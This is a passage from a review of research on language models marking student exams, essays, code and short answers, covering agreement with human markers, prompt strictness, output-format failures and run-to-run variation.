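| University exam questions | 771 answers | 0.61 to 0.69 | 20% to 25% |
| Short essays | 55 scripts of five essays | −0.01 to 0.15 | 10% to 25% |
| Plots made with code | 100 submissions of 14 plots | 0.84 to 0.91 | 6% to 10% |

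GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in the first two rows, because the department couldn't use its students' exam scripts. Yeadon and colleagues therefore treat those figures as an upper limit on what to expect with real students. The essays and plots were a mixture of student and AI work.

On the school and textbook questions, giving the models the correct solution raised the rank correlations to between 0.82 and 0.89 and cut the error of the five models' averaged mark from 12.7% to 8.3%. The error for a single human marker, measured against the majority of three, was 5.1%. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied deliberately wrong solutions, for example with a sign flipped or the main number doubled, the models' error rose to 31.6%. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer. A misprint in a mark scheme could cause similar errors in every script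 in a real exam, whereas a human examiner might well notice the misprint.

Giving the models the correct solution had a smaller drawback. It reduced the cases in which all five models gave full marks and the human reference was zero from 13 to 2, but the opposite cases rose from 9 to 12. The models were too rigid about rounding, rough estimates and unfamiliar wording. For example, one question asked how many yards longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one. The textbook answer was 9.4, and all five models gave no marks for 9.361.

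The models ranked the essays about as well as a single human marker did, which was almost at random. Five experienced markers had read every script, and the rank correlation between pairs of them averaged 0.054. By Uto's reasoning about error in human marks, a machine that marked every essay at its true quality would then correlate at only about 0.39 with the average of the five, and a machine exactly as good as one of the human markers would reach about 0.07. The models ranged from −0.01 to 0.15, with a margin of error of roughly 0.26 either way. Because the human markers agreed so little, the experiment can't show how the models would do on essays that people can rank.

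Yeadon and colleagues then added five marked scripts to the prompt, spanning the range of marks. The average error of the combined models fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than half the 6.8 marks by which two people typically differed. This does not show that the models marked better than people, because the rank correlation was still only 0.03. The models had learned from the examples where marks usually fall, but not how to tell which essays were better. Their error could still be low because the average of five markers who barely agree hardly varies from script to script. A rough calculation from the published spread suggests that giving every script the same average mark would have produced an error of about 2.3 marks.

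The plots came from a laboratory course in which students write code to display results. Three people marked each plot from 0 to 5. Gemini's total out of 70 was off by 4.2 marks on average, while pairs of human markers differed by 2.4 to 5.2. Yeadon and colleagues attribute the contrast with the essays to how far each task can be marked on explicit, observable features. A good plot has sensible axes, labels, units and scales, whereas a good essay needs relevance, structure and a sound argument, which markers weigh differently.

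That is plausible, but the plots had other advantages. The AI-made submissions averaged 41 out of 70 and the student submissions 64, so the pool contained large differences in quality that were easy to rank. Relative to the marking scale, the spread of human marks was more than three times as wide for the plots as for the essays. Machine marking also doesn't fail on all essays, since the best models in Corsi and colleagues' test had a rank correlation of nearly 0.7 on Cambridge exam essays.

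Hardy gathered results on ten short-answer questions for schoolchildren from a 2012 competition, some on science and some on reading, and found that models agreed with people less well on the reading questions. One of these asked the children to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. People agreed with each other best on this question, with a QWK of 0.97, but the best model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50. In Hardy's own trials, models often accepted "helping" or "frustrated" as a trait, although these describe what Rose does or feels in one scene, and more detailed instructions made little difference. Machine marking therefore needs features that the model itself can recognise reliably, which an explicit criterion and close agreement between examiners don't guarantee.

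Hardy reports that how closely human markers agreed on a question had no measurable effect on how well models graded it. But the estimate is based on only ten questions, too few to rule out a fairly strong relation in either direction.

### The gap between model types

Hardy's most quoted result compares encoder models with decoder models. Encoders such as BERT process a whole answer at once and interpret each word using the words on both sides. Decoders such as GPT work from left to right and learn by predicting the next word. Hardy writes in the summary that decoders "underperform encoders by 0.37", a figure that is easily mistaken for a difference in QWK.

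Hardy first converted every QWK, written $\kappa$, to a scale called Fisher's $z$, because QWK values bunch up as they approach 1:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

On that scale the gap is about 0.39, which becomes 0.37 if it is converted back as if it were a QWK. The actual loss of agreement depends on the starting QWK. An encoder with a QWK of 0.76 has a $z$ of 1.00. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.61, which corresponds to a QWK of 0.54, a loss of 0.22. For an encoder that starts at 0.90, the loss would be 0.11. Hardy advises readers to rely on the direction of the effects, not their size.

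Even the direction of the gap between encoders and decoders is open to doubt. Of the 890 results, 320 came from encoders, all fine-tuned on marked answers. The other 570 came from decoders, and in 490 of these the model was only prompted. The analysis tries to adjust for training method, but it has just 80 results from fine-tuned decoders to separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training. One study supplied 360 of the results and had the lowest typical agreement of the eight included. Hardy suspects that it matched answers with the wrong marks on one question. Without that study and another that Hardy faults, 490 results remain, and the gap is statistically significant in only one of nine versions of the analysis.

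The models in the meta-analysis are also old. The newest are GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 mini (2025), and much of the encoder evidence comes from BERT (2018). The meta-analysis is good evidence that prompting those models worked worse than fine-tuning small ones on this set of questions.

Hardy found 75 papers that had tested language models on these questions. Of these, 65 didn't report QWK, the standard measure for the set, for all ten questions. Hardy believes that many researchers left out poor results. If so, the published results make machine marking look better than it is.

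### Answers that are hard to mark

An average can hide a machine that does well on easy answers and fails on difficult ones. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, separated the two with item response theory, a method that test designers normally use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the models took the place of the students, and each student answer became a question that a model could get right or wrong. The chance that model $i$ gives answer $j$ the correct label is

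$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j + u)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's marking ability, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the answer, and $u$ adjusts for models that happen to be better or worse on a particular question. Leaving out the adjustment, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%.

Cong and colleagues tested 17 small open-weight models on two sets of science answers from 2013. Experts had given each answer one of five labels: correct, partially correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject. The researchers sorted the answers into five equal groups by difficulty. On the hardest group in the broader of the two sets, the five models they describe in detail labeled between 2.1% and 16.6% of answers correctly, compared with about 20% for labels picked at random.

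Low accuracy on the hardest group is partly a result of how difficulty was estimated. The estimates come from the mistakes of these same models, so the hardest group consists of the answers that most of them got wrong. The differences between models are more informative. On the second set, OpenChat-3.5 still labelled 67% of the next-hardest group correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B labelled almost none correctly. Models with similar overall scores could differ a lot in how fast their accuracy fell as difficulty rose.

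On harder answers, models more often chose "partially correct or incomplete" when experts had chosen another category, much like the compression of numerical marks toward the middle of a scale. Hard answers tended to resemble the reference answer less, to contradict it, or to differ from what other students wrote. These correlations were modest, at about 0.3 at most. The link between difficulty and unusual answers could disadvantage students whose answers are unusual but valid.

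Some of the hardest answers may have the wrong label. If an expert made a mistake, every competent model would disagree with the expert, and the method would rate the answer as extremely difficult. A second expert could find out how often this happened with little work by reading only the hardest group.

### Errors that models share

Universities often deal with unreliable human marking by asking for a second opinion, and Corsi and colleagues tested a similar approach with machines by taking a weighted average of the three models' marks. The average had a QWK within about 0.01 of the best single model's at each university, a difference that chance could explain. Its one practical benefit was that nobody had to know in advance which model would be best.

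Averaging helps when markers make different mistakes, but these models mostly made the same ones. All three marked too high, or all three too low, on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Each model gave nearly the same marks when it repeated the job five times, so random variation between runs wasn't the cause. Agreement among the models was not a sign of accuracy, since it was highest at Manchester, where they agreed least with human markers.

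Errors in the human marks could also contribute to these figures. If a person gave 72 to an essay that deserved 62, three accurate models would all give it a lower mark, and the comparison would count this as a shared error. Corsi and colleagues adjusted for the human mark and still found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between the models' errors, but the adjustment can't separate a shared bias from a shared, correct judgment of the essay. Only more human marks for the same assignments could do that. At least part of the overlap is bias, because the compression is stronger than error in the human marks can explain.

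Cong and colleagues' data support the same conclusion for short answers. They split their 17 models at random into two halves and estimated the difficulty of each answer separately for each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.79, so answers that were hard for one half were usually hard for the other.

Disagreement between models can still help decide which answers a person should check. Yeadon and colleagues found that, on the school and textbook physics questions, the five models' marks differed most where their average was most wrong. Sending a human marker the 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most would have caught 59% of the total error. The method depends on each question having one right answer, so that when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. It worked less well on university exam questions, no better than random selection on the plots, and worse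 than random on the essays.

### What the marks follow

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and spelling errors, because agreement figures can't show what the marks were based on. The human marks correlated reliably with 5 of these features, and the averaged machine marks with 20.

The researchers then condensed the features into six broader measures. Together with the university the work came from, these accounted for 11% of the variation in human marks and between 32% and 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Error in the human marks widens this gap, because no feature can predict a marker's random slips. But even if only 47% of the variation in human marks were real (the bottom of Dracup's range), the features would account for about 24% of the real part, still clearly less than for any of the models.

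The models mostly gave extra weight to features that people also reward, especially length combined with density of information, and a rich vocabulary. The exception was sentence complexity, which predicted every model's marks but had no detectable relation to the human marks. By a rough calculation, an assignment with sentences one standard deviation more complex than average gained slightly less than one mark. Even this small effect is unwelcome, because the way students build sentences depends partly on their schooling and first language, and one mark can decide a degree class. The tendency to give features extra weight did not hold everywhere. At Nottingham, the machine marks correlated more strongly than the human marks with only 14 of the 33 features.

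None of this proves that the models responded to the features themselves. Students who write complex sentences may also argue in ways that earn higher marks from the models. To settle this, researchers would need to simplify the sentences of real essays without changing the argument, then have the models mark both versions.

### Choosing the better of two scripts

Comparative judgement avoids the mark scale altogether. A judge sees two scripts and decides which is better, without giving either a mark. After many such decisions, a program works out a quality score $q$ for every script, usually on the assumption that

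$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

This has the same form as Cong and colleagues' model, with a second script in place of the difficulty. A language model can act as the judge, and its tendency to give everything a mark near 61 then does no harm as long as it can still identify the better of two essays. Any bias toward long or elaborate writing is as damaging as before.

The method requires many decisions. If each of 100 scripts appears in ten comparisons, the judges must read 500 pairs, whereas direct marking would require only 100 marks. Software can handle this heavy workload much more easily than teachers can.

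*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reviews about a year of using AI judges alongside human ones at No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools and where both authors work. It reports that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that the AI and a person do so 82–83% of the time. If judges' mistakes were independent and every pair equally difficult, a person would pick the truly better piece about 92% of the time and the AI about 89%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide.

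These percentages can't be compared with the QWK values from direct marking. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement, and the result depends heavily on which scripts are paired, since almost anyone can tell a very good script from a very poor one. The figures also come from the company that sells the service.

Christodoulou and Wheadon know that agreement between AI and human judges isn't enough, and offer two further checks. Pupils' scores in one session correlated with their scores in the next about as well with AI judges as with human ones, and AI scores rose with age as earlier research would predict, quickly at first and then more slowly. But a machine that only counted words might pass both checks, because older children write more and a child who writes a lot in one session will often do so in the next. A better test would use pairs in which the shorter script is clearly better.

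Christodoulou reads through the largest disagreements between human and machine after every assessment, and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by poor handwriting. An ordinary comparison, which treats the human decision as correct, would count these human errors as machine errors.

Comparative judgement suits extended writing, where examiners find it hard to say why an essay deserves 14 and not 15. It adds little on a two-mark science question with a clear mark scheme. It also produces only relative positions, so someone still has to set the grade boundaries, for example by including scripts whose grades are already settled. It is unclear from these studies whether it is more accurate than having the same model mark essays directly, because Christodoulou and Wheadon worked with children's writing and Corsi and colleagues with degree assignments. A fair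 trial would use both methods on the same scripts, with several human marks for each script.

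## Experiments that vary the instructions, the output format and the run

When a machine's marks differ from human ones, the cause may be the model, the wording of the prompt, the software that reads the reply or chance. Researchers can't separate these causes just by comparing the two sets of marks, so they keep the students' answers fixed, change one thing and have the machine mark everything again.

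Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had 24 models grade two practical exams from one university. Students had written code for a computer vision exam (570 students, 35 marks) and a machine learning exam (1,038 students, about 65 marks). Two people had independently marked every script, and the average of their marks was the reference mark. Seventeen of the models were open, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and seven were closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model received the question, the rubric, a reference solution and the student's code.

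On the computer vision exam, the two human markers differed by 2.61 marks on average. The most accurate machine, Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral prompt, was only 1.64 marks away from their average. As Uto's analysis showed, measuring against an average of two markers flatters the machine, so Habibullah and colleagues also compared the machine's mark $M$ with each human mark, $H_1$ and $H_2$, separately:

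$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|M-H_1| + |M-H_2|\big) - |H_1-H_2|$$

A negative average $d$ means the machine agrees with the two human markers better than they agree with each other. Gemini 3 Flash was 2.23 marks from one marker and 1.92 from the other, which gives an average $d$ of −0.54. So it still agreed with other markers better than a typical human marker did, but nobody had an independent way to establish the correct mark.

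### One strict instruction

The neutral prompt described the model as a strict but fair teaching assistant. The main experiment replaced that sentence with three others, which described the model as a harsh teaching assistant, told it to give the minimum defensible score for any task that was incomplete, buggy or at odds with the rubric, and included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." A lecturer worried about generous marking could easily write something similar.

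All 17 open models became less accurate on the computer vision exam. Habibullah and colleagues treat an average error of 8 marks out of 35, about three times the difference between two human markers, as the limit of usable marking, and fourteen models reached or exceeded it. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and two models were close to it, at 7.92 and 8.77. But eleven had errors above 11 marks, and three gave almost everyone zero. The table shows the average errors of some of the models on both exams.

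| Marker | Computer vision, neutral | Computer vision, strict | Machine learning, neutral | Machine learning, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, compared with each other | 2.61 | – | 5.13 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (open) | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
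| Qwen3-Coder-30B (open) | 4.50 | 14.91 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (open) | 5.66 | 21.02 | 5.60 | 18.49 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (open) | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 7.31 | 26.04 | 13.16 | 29.58 |

Errors near 26 on the computer vision exam are about the largest that harsh grading can produce, because the average reference mark was about 26 and a model can't give a mark below zero.

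To find out which words did the damage, Habibullah and colleagues kept the "harsh teaching assistant" sentence and added the two rules separately. These are the average errors on the computer vision exam:

| Model | Neutral | "Harsh" only | Plus minimum-score rule | Plus no-partial-credit rule | Plus both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
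| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The adjective describing the teaching assistant mattered little. Even with "fair" in the prompt, adding both rules left Mistral-Small-24B with an error of 25.05. Two other demanding instructions, which asked for precision but did not forbid partial credit, each put only 2 of 13 open models over the limit. Larger models were not reliably safer. Both models with more than 106 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stayed usable, but both belong to the Qwen family, so size may not be the reason.

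The ban on partial credit was also impossible to apply properly. Habibullah and colleagues had removed all printed results and plots from the students' files, and no one ran the code, so a model could only guess from reading the code whether a task "ran correctly". A model that treated every task as doubtful would have had grounds to award no marks. This can't be the whole explanation, since the closed models had the same incomplete information and did much better.

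The leading closed models also shifted, but by less. GPT-5.5's signed error went from −1.65 to −4.25, so the average student would have lost a further 2.6 marks out of 35, or about 7%. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model under the neutral prompt. It marked only about the first 99 scripts with the strict prompt, and its average error on them rose from about 1.2 to 4.2. Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, was more vulnerable to instructions to be lenient. On the machine learning exam, it gave students an average of 17.8 marks too many under the lenient prompt.

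### Three patterns of failure

Average error measures how bad the marking was but doesn't show what went wrong. Habibullah and colleagues counted how many students who had received zero on the first question still earned marks on the second. That count and the frequency of the zeros separated 19 runs with the strict instruction (the 17 open models and two from Google) into three groups.

Five models zeroed whole scripts. Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B did this to every student, and GLM-4.5-Air to 63% of them.

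Another five models gave zeros on single questions but still marked the rest. Qwen3-Coder-30B gave 357 of the 570 students zero on the first question, but gave 274 of those students marks on the second.

The remaining nine models were harsh throughout but rarely gave zeros. Gemma-3-27B gave no zeros on the first question but still marked students 11.5 marks too low on average. This pattern would be the hardest to notice without human marks, because the results would look like those of a difficult exam. Zeros on one question could be mistaken for a sign that many students had skipped it.

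Habibullah and colleagues read the written reasons for each zero on the first question from two of the models that gave zeros on individual questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had awarded marks in its reasons for 86 of 437 zeros (20%), and Qwen3-Coder-30B had done so for 152 of 357 (43%). In one case, both human graders had given the full 12 marks. The model wrote that the student had completed most tasks correctly and listed credits adding up to 10, but put 0 in the field for the mark.

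Habibullah and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The prompt may have contradicted itself, because the rubric listed marks for each part of a task while the strict instruction banned partial credit. The models may then have followed the rubric when writing their reasons and the ban when giving the mark. If so, removing the list of part-marks should have reduced the error, but it increased the error in all five models tested on the computer vision exam, by between 0.15 and 6.42 marks. On the machine learning exam, removing the list made two of the five models clearly less accurate and made little difference to the others.

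### Why the same instruction helped on another exam

On the machine learning exam, the strict instruction made ten open models worse and seven better. Under the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 open models had marked this exam too high, by up to 14.9 marks. The seven improved because the strict instruction happened to offset this error, not because they assessed code any better.

With Qwen3-Coder-30B, switching from the neutral prompt to the strict one changed the signed error from −2.7 to −14.9 on the computer vision exam and from +10.4 to −1.6 on the machine learning exam. The strict prompt took about 12 marks off the average script in both exams, which moved the average much further from the human marks in computer vision and brought it close to them in machine learning. Nobody could have predicted this without human marks from the exam in question.

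Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found a similar effect with recent closed models and a milder change to the prompt. Six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini marked 28 scripts from a seven-question university exam in discrete mathematics. A strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, while a liberal one also allowed credit for valid ideas expressed imperfectly. The liberal prompt reduced the average error in the total mark for every version, for example from 12.7 marks to 8.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 18.4 to 13.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An error of 8 marks is still large, because the human totals spanned only about 30 marks, judging by the normalised errors in the paper.

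Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal prompt after early results had shown the strict one to be too harsh, so some improvement was to be expected. The liberal prompt didn't necessarily help distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, but with 28 students, the 95% interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, so the fall could be chance. In both exam studies, changing how strict the model was told to be mostly moved marks up or down. Before adding such an instruction, an exam body needs to know the signed error on its own exam, meaning how far marks are too high or too low on average. If the error is uniform, adding or subtracting a constant corrects it more predictably than telling the model to be stricter or more lenient.

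### Other changes to the prompt

The effects of other changes were just as hard to predict from one exam to the next. Removing the reference solution cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's error on the computer vision exam from 7.5 marks to 3.1, perhaps because the model had been penalising students whose approach differed from the reference. On the machine learning exam, removing it made almost no difference to that model's error. Flash-Lite's error increased on both exams. Across the 17 open models, accuracy on one exam had almost no correlation with accuracy on the other (−0.07), so a model's ranking on one exam did not predict its ranking on the other.

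Changes that seem irrelevant to the marking can also affect a model's marks. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reviews evidence that small rewordings change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. In Corsi and colleagues' test of 27 prompts, the choice of prompt alone moved one model's average mark by up to a third of a degree class relative to the human marks. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers general judging tasks rather than exams, found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

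Marking order matters if the model can see its earlier work. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) compared marking each software engineering submission in a new chat with marking them all in sequence in one chat. The continuous chat shifted the marks significantly, and identical submissions ranked differently depending on their place in the queue. Starting a new chat for every answer avoids this with little extra effort.

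### Repairing the fault

Habibullah and colleagues first tried to recover the accuracy lost under the strict instruction by changing the prompts, using four open models and the first 100 computer vision students. In one method, the model marked each line of the rubric in a separate call, with the strict instruction still in place. This brought GLM-4-32B back into the usable range, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's error fell only from 21.2 to 20.0, and Llama-3.1-8B gave zero on every line. In the other method, the model marked each question once with the strict prompt and once with the neutral one, then settled the differences in a third call. This returned all four models to roughly the accuracy they had with the neutral prompt, but removing the strict instruction would have achieved about the same with one call instead of three.

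Fine-tuning worked much better. Habibullah and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights for each of five small open models, leaving the original weights unchanged. They used about 3,900 answers from both exams, each paired with the average of its two human marks, and tested the fine-tuned models on scripts from students excluded from the training data.

| | Computer vision | Machine learning |
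|---|---|---|
| Two people, compared with each other | 2.83 | 5.19 |
| Five models before fine-tuning | 4.06 to 7.99 | 4.66 to 12.30 |
| Five models after fine-tuning | 1.75 to 2.01 | 3.29 to 3.53 |

In the stricter comparison with each human marker separately, the tuned models did significantly better than the marker in nine of ten cases and about equally well in the tenth. The strict instruction also had little effect after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it had raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the computer vision exam from 4.1 to 23.8, but afterwards the error was 1.9 with either instruction. Across all five models, harsh instructions added at most 0.32 marks to the error, while a lenient one still added up to 1.8.

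The test students had answered the same questions as the students in the training material, which isn't possible with a new exam. Models tuned on only one exam improved on the other, with average error falling from 7.95 to 5.36 on the machine learning exam and from 5.54 to 3.57 on the computer vision exam, but they were still less accurate than models trained on the right questions. Tuned models may be so steady because they respond less to their instructions. Habibullah and colleagues varied only the instruction about strictness, so their results can't settle this. A less responsive model is useful when an instruction is bad, but an examiner who corrects an error in the mark scheme halfway through marking needs the model to follow the change.

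### Kinds of format violation

Even an accurate model is no use if its mark never reaches the results file. The table lists the ways a mark can fail to get there, along with two faults that can occur in correctly formatted replies.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | The reply breaks off before the mark | Try again, then send the answer to a person |
| Unreadable output | The mark is there, but not in the form that the software expects | Enforce the form, and test the software on real replies |
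| Mark off the scale | 3 out of 2 | Allow only the possible marks |
| Skipped sub-question | Marks for parts (a) and (c), none for (b) | Require a separate mark for every part |
| Wrong total | Marks of 1, 1 and 0 reported as 3 | Let software add up the marks |
| Refusal | The model declines to mark, or gives nearly every student zero | Set an alarm for unusual numbers of zeros, and have people mark the answers |
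| Mark contradicts the reasons | Reasons award 10 marks, the mark is 0 | Compare the two automatically and send mismatches to a person |

Published failure rates vary a lot, and few come from exams. In most of Habibullah and colleagues' runs on the computer vision exam, every student received a mark. In one run with Flash-Lite, 13 of about 1,710 answers (0.76%) received no mark. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B, a small open model, failed to convert essay-marking replies into a readable form in under 7% of cases.

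The largest count comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), in which a model graded answers to cybersecurity questions in 486,620 calls. The model had to reply in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. On the 72,100 open-ended answers, 99.99% of the replies were valid JSON, but only 97.87% contained an extracted answer that the software could use. Some of the gap wasn't due to grader error, because some answers named several candidates without choosing one. Even so, the gap shows that the rate of valid JSON is a poor measure of how many replies have the necessary content.

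Marking through an ordinary chat window can cause additional failures. Sapkota and Murshed report that Claude Opus 4.7 hit a usage limit partway through, that Gemini sometimes couldn't find the file of answers, and that they had to split the scripts into three batches for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A few marks were missing at the end, including Claude Sonnet 4.6's mark for one student on the last question.

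Software sometimes rejects replies that a person could read easily. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined the software that scores vision-language models on standard tests. One program rejected 507 replies from a Llama model, and 460 of them put the chosen letter in brackets when the required format had none. On another test, a model followed the required format every time, but its score was 0.784 if the program took the last answer in each reply and 0.689 if it took the first. Marking software could similarly record the wrong mark when a reply considers 2 marks before settling on 1.

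### What an enforced format can and can't fix

A language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It calculates how probable every possible next token is, and the software picks one. With schema-constrained output, the software excludes any token that would break a prescribed format, called a schema. If the schema allows only 0, 1 or 2 in the field for the mark, the model can't return 3 or "nearly two". *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a schema with a true/false field for each criterion in the rubric.

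This deals with most unreadable replies, marks outside the scale and skipped parts, but it can't help if the reply breaks off early. Habibullah and colleagues have logs for 709 answers that Google's models never successfully marked, despite an enforced schema. In 705 of them, the reply had reached the maximum length, and only 4 contained invalid JSON. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a study of question answering, also reports that most unreadable replies had stopped early, and that stray quotation marks appeared inside fields even though a schema was enforced.

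Enforcing an output schema does not improve the judgement behind a mark. In a comparison by Habibullah and colleagues, it changed no marks and made the open models take 6.9 times as long. A schema can also hide a problem. If it permits only 0, 1 and 2, the model has to give one of those marks even to an illegible page. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes a better arrangement from a machine learning course, where each reply also has a field for requesting human review.

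Retrying can fix a failed reply, but the second attempt has to differ from the first. Habibullah and colleagues found 14 answers that Flash-Lite failed to mark on any of five attempts at its most predictable setting. With some randomness switched on, it marked all 14 every time. *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla* (2026) instead adds an instruction to correct the fault and allows at most two retries. Hajizada and colleagues also limit retries, then pass the answer to a person.

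Their software changes any mark off the scale to the nearest possible mark, which stops a manipulated reply from producing an absurd result. This is risky for ordinary errors. If a model returns 8 on a five-mark question, it may have graded out of 10, and the student would get full marks for an answer worth 4. Sending marks that are off the scale to a person is safer.

### Adding up the marks

Ordinary software should calculate the total, because it adds correctly every time. A language model produces a total by choosing likely tokens, so the total may not match the individual marks. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on students' software design diagrams, found that the models' totals were frequently wrong. The researchers removed the total from the reply and had a program add up the marks for each criterion. A program can also apply rules such as "any two of these four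 points" or a limit on the marks for one part.

Separate marks also make contradictions easier to find. For the script with 10 marks in the reasons and 0 in the mark field, a program that added up the listed credits would have recorded 10, much closer to the 12 that both people gave. This only recovers marks that the model awarded somewhere, and under the strict instruction Llama-3.1-8B awarded none on any line of the rubric.

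### From failed answers to affected students

A failure rate that looks negligible per answer can affect many students. Suppose 0.2% of answers end up without a usable mark and every student answers 30 questions. If failures are independent, the share of students with at least one is

$$1 - 0.998^{30} \approx 0.058$$

or 5.8%. In an exam with 100,000 candidates, that means 6,000 failed answers and about 5,800 affected students. At the 0.76% of the Flash-Lite run, about a fifth of all students would be affected.

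The harm from a software failure during grading depends on what the software records. If it records a zero, the student loses any marks the answer deserved, and the result looks the same as a zero for a wrong answer. The usual accuracy measures would barely change. With two-mark questions on which students average 1.2 marks, a failure rate of 0.2% lowers the average total by only 0.07 marks. But if the software fails on a full-mark answer, that student loses 2 marks and possibly a grade.

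Marks given by people can go missing in the same way. For nine of the 1,038 students in the machine learning exam, the records showed a zero from one human marker and real marks from the other. Habibullah and colleagues concluded that the zeros were missing entries. Averaging the two markers' results would have halved those students' marks.

Failures may also be concentrated among certain students. When Habibullah and colleagues added worked examples to Flash-Lite's prompt for the machine learning exam, the longer prompt caused permanent failures for 334 students. Human graders had given these students an average mark of 32.8, against 28.0 for the others, so recording the failures as zeros would have penalized stronger students more. Excluding these students from the accuracy figures, as researchers often do, would have made the remaining group unrepresentative.

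When the software fails to mark an answer, the safe course is to record the mark as missing and withhold the result until a person has marked the answer. In the example with 100,000 candidates, people would have to mark 6,000 of the 3 million answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on early reading, never counts an unreadable reply as wrong and records how the software reached its verdict on every item. An exam body would need a similar record to answer a student's appeal.

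### Same answer, different mark

Run-to-run variation is the difference between marks when the same model marks the same answer again with the same prompt. Some of it is deliberate. The software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest ones. If the model gives token $i$ a score $s_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

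$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model is 55% likely to give an answer 1 mark and 45% likely to give it 2. Marking the answer twice would produce different marks about half the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 60% and 40%. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the mark should always be 1.

A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical marks. Companies process many customers' requests together, and the mix keeps changing. This can alter the order in which the computer adds up long lists of numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. Yeadon and colleagues add that in models made of several specialised parts, a request's route through those parts can vary. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and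 all later text then builds on that token. Some models don't offer a temperature of 0.

| Work marked | Model | Runs | Identical in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision answers (Habibullah and colleagues) | Flash-Lite, temperature 0 | 5 | 100% of marks |
| Machine learning answers (Habibullah and colleagues) | Flash-Lite, temperature 0 | 5 | 59% of marks |
| School and textbook physics (Yeadon and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2, temperature 0 | 5 | 89% to 93% of marks |
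| Physics essays, five per script (Yeadon and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2, temperature 0 | 6 | 0 of 60 totals |
| Machine learning homework (Hajizada and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 5 | 15 of 23 totals |
| Machine learning homework (Hajizada and colleagues) | GPT-5, temperature 1 | 5 | 3 of 23 totals |

Totals vary more often than single marks. If each of ten marks is the same in 95% of cases, all ten are the same only 60% of the time. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments* compared pairs of runs on handwritten exams and found identical totals in about two-thirds of them. Flash-Lite's results on the two programming exams are harder to dismiss, because they show that an exam body can't assume a model that was repeatable on the last exam will be repeatable on a new one.

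Hajizada and colleagues attribute GPT-5's instability to its minimum temperature of 1, and advise against using models with this restriction without extra checks. The temperature is probably part of the reason, but GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such minimum, gave only 11 of the 23 students the same total each time, so the choice of model matters too.

The essay totals in Yeadon and colleagues' test had a typical spread of about 3 marks out of 100 between runs, and one script varied by as much as 15. With a spread of 3, a student whose average machine mark is one mark above a grade boundary has about a 37% chance of falling below it in any single run. Averaging the marks from five runs reduces the spread to about 1.3 marks and the chance to about 23%.

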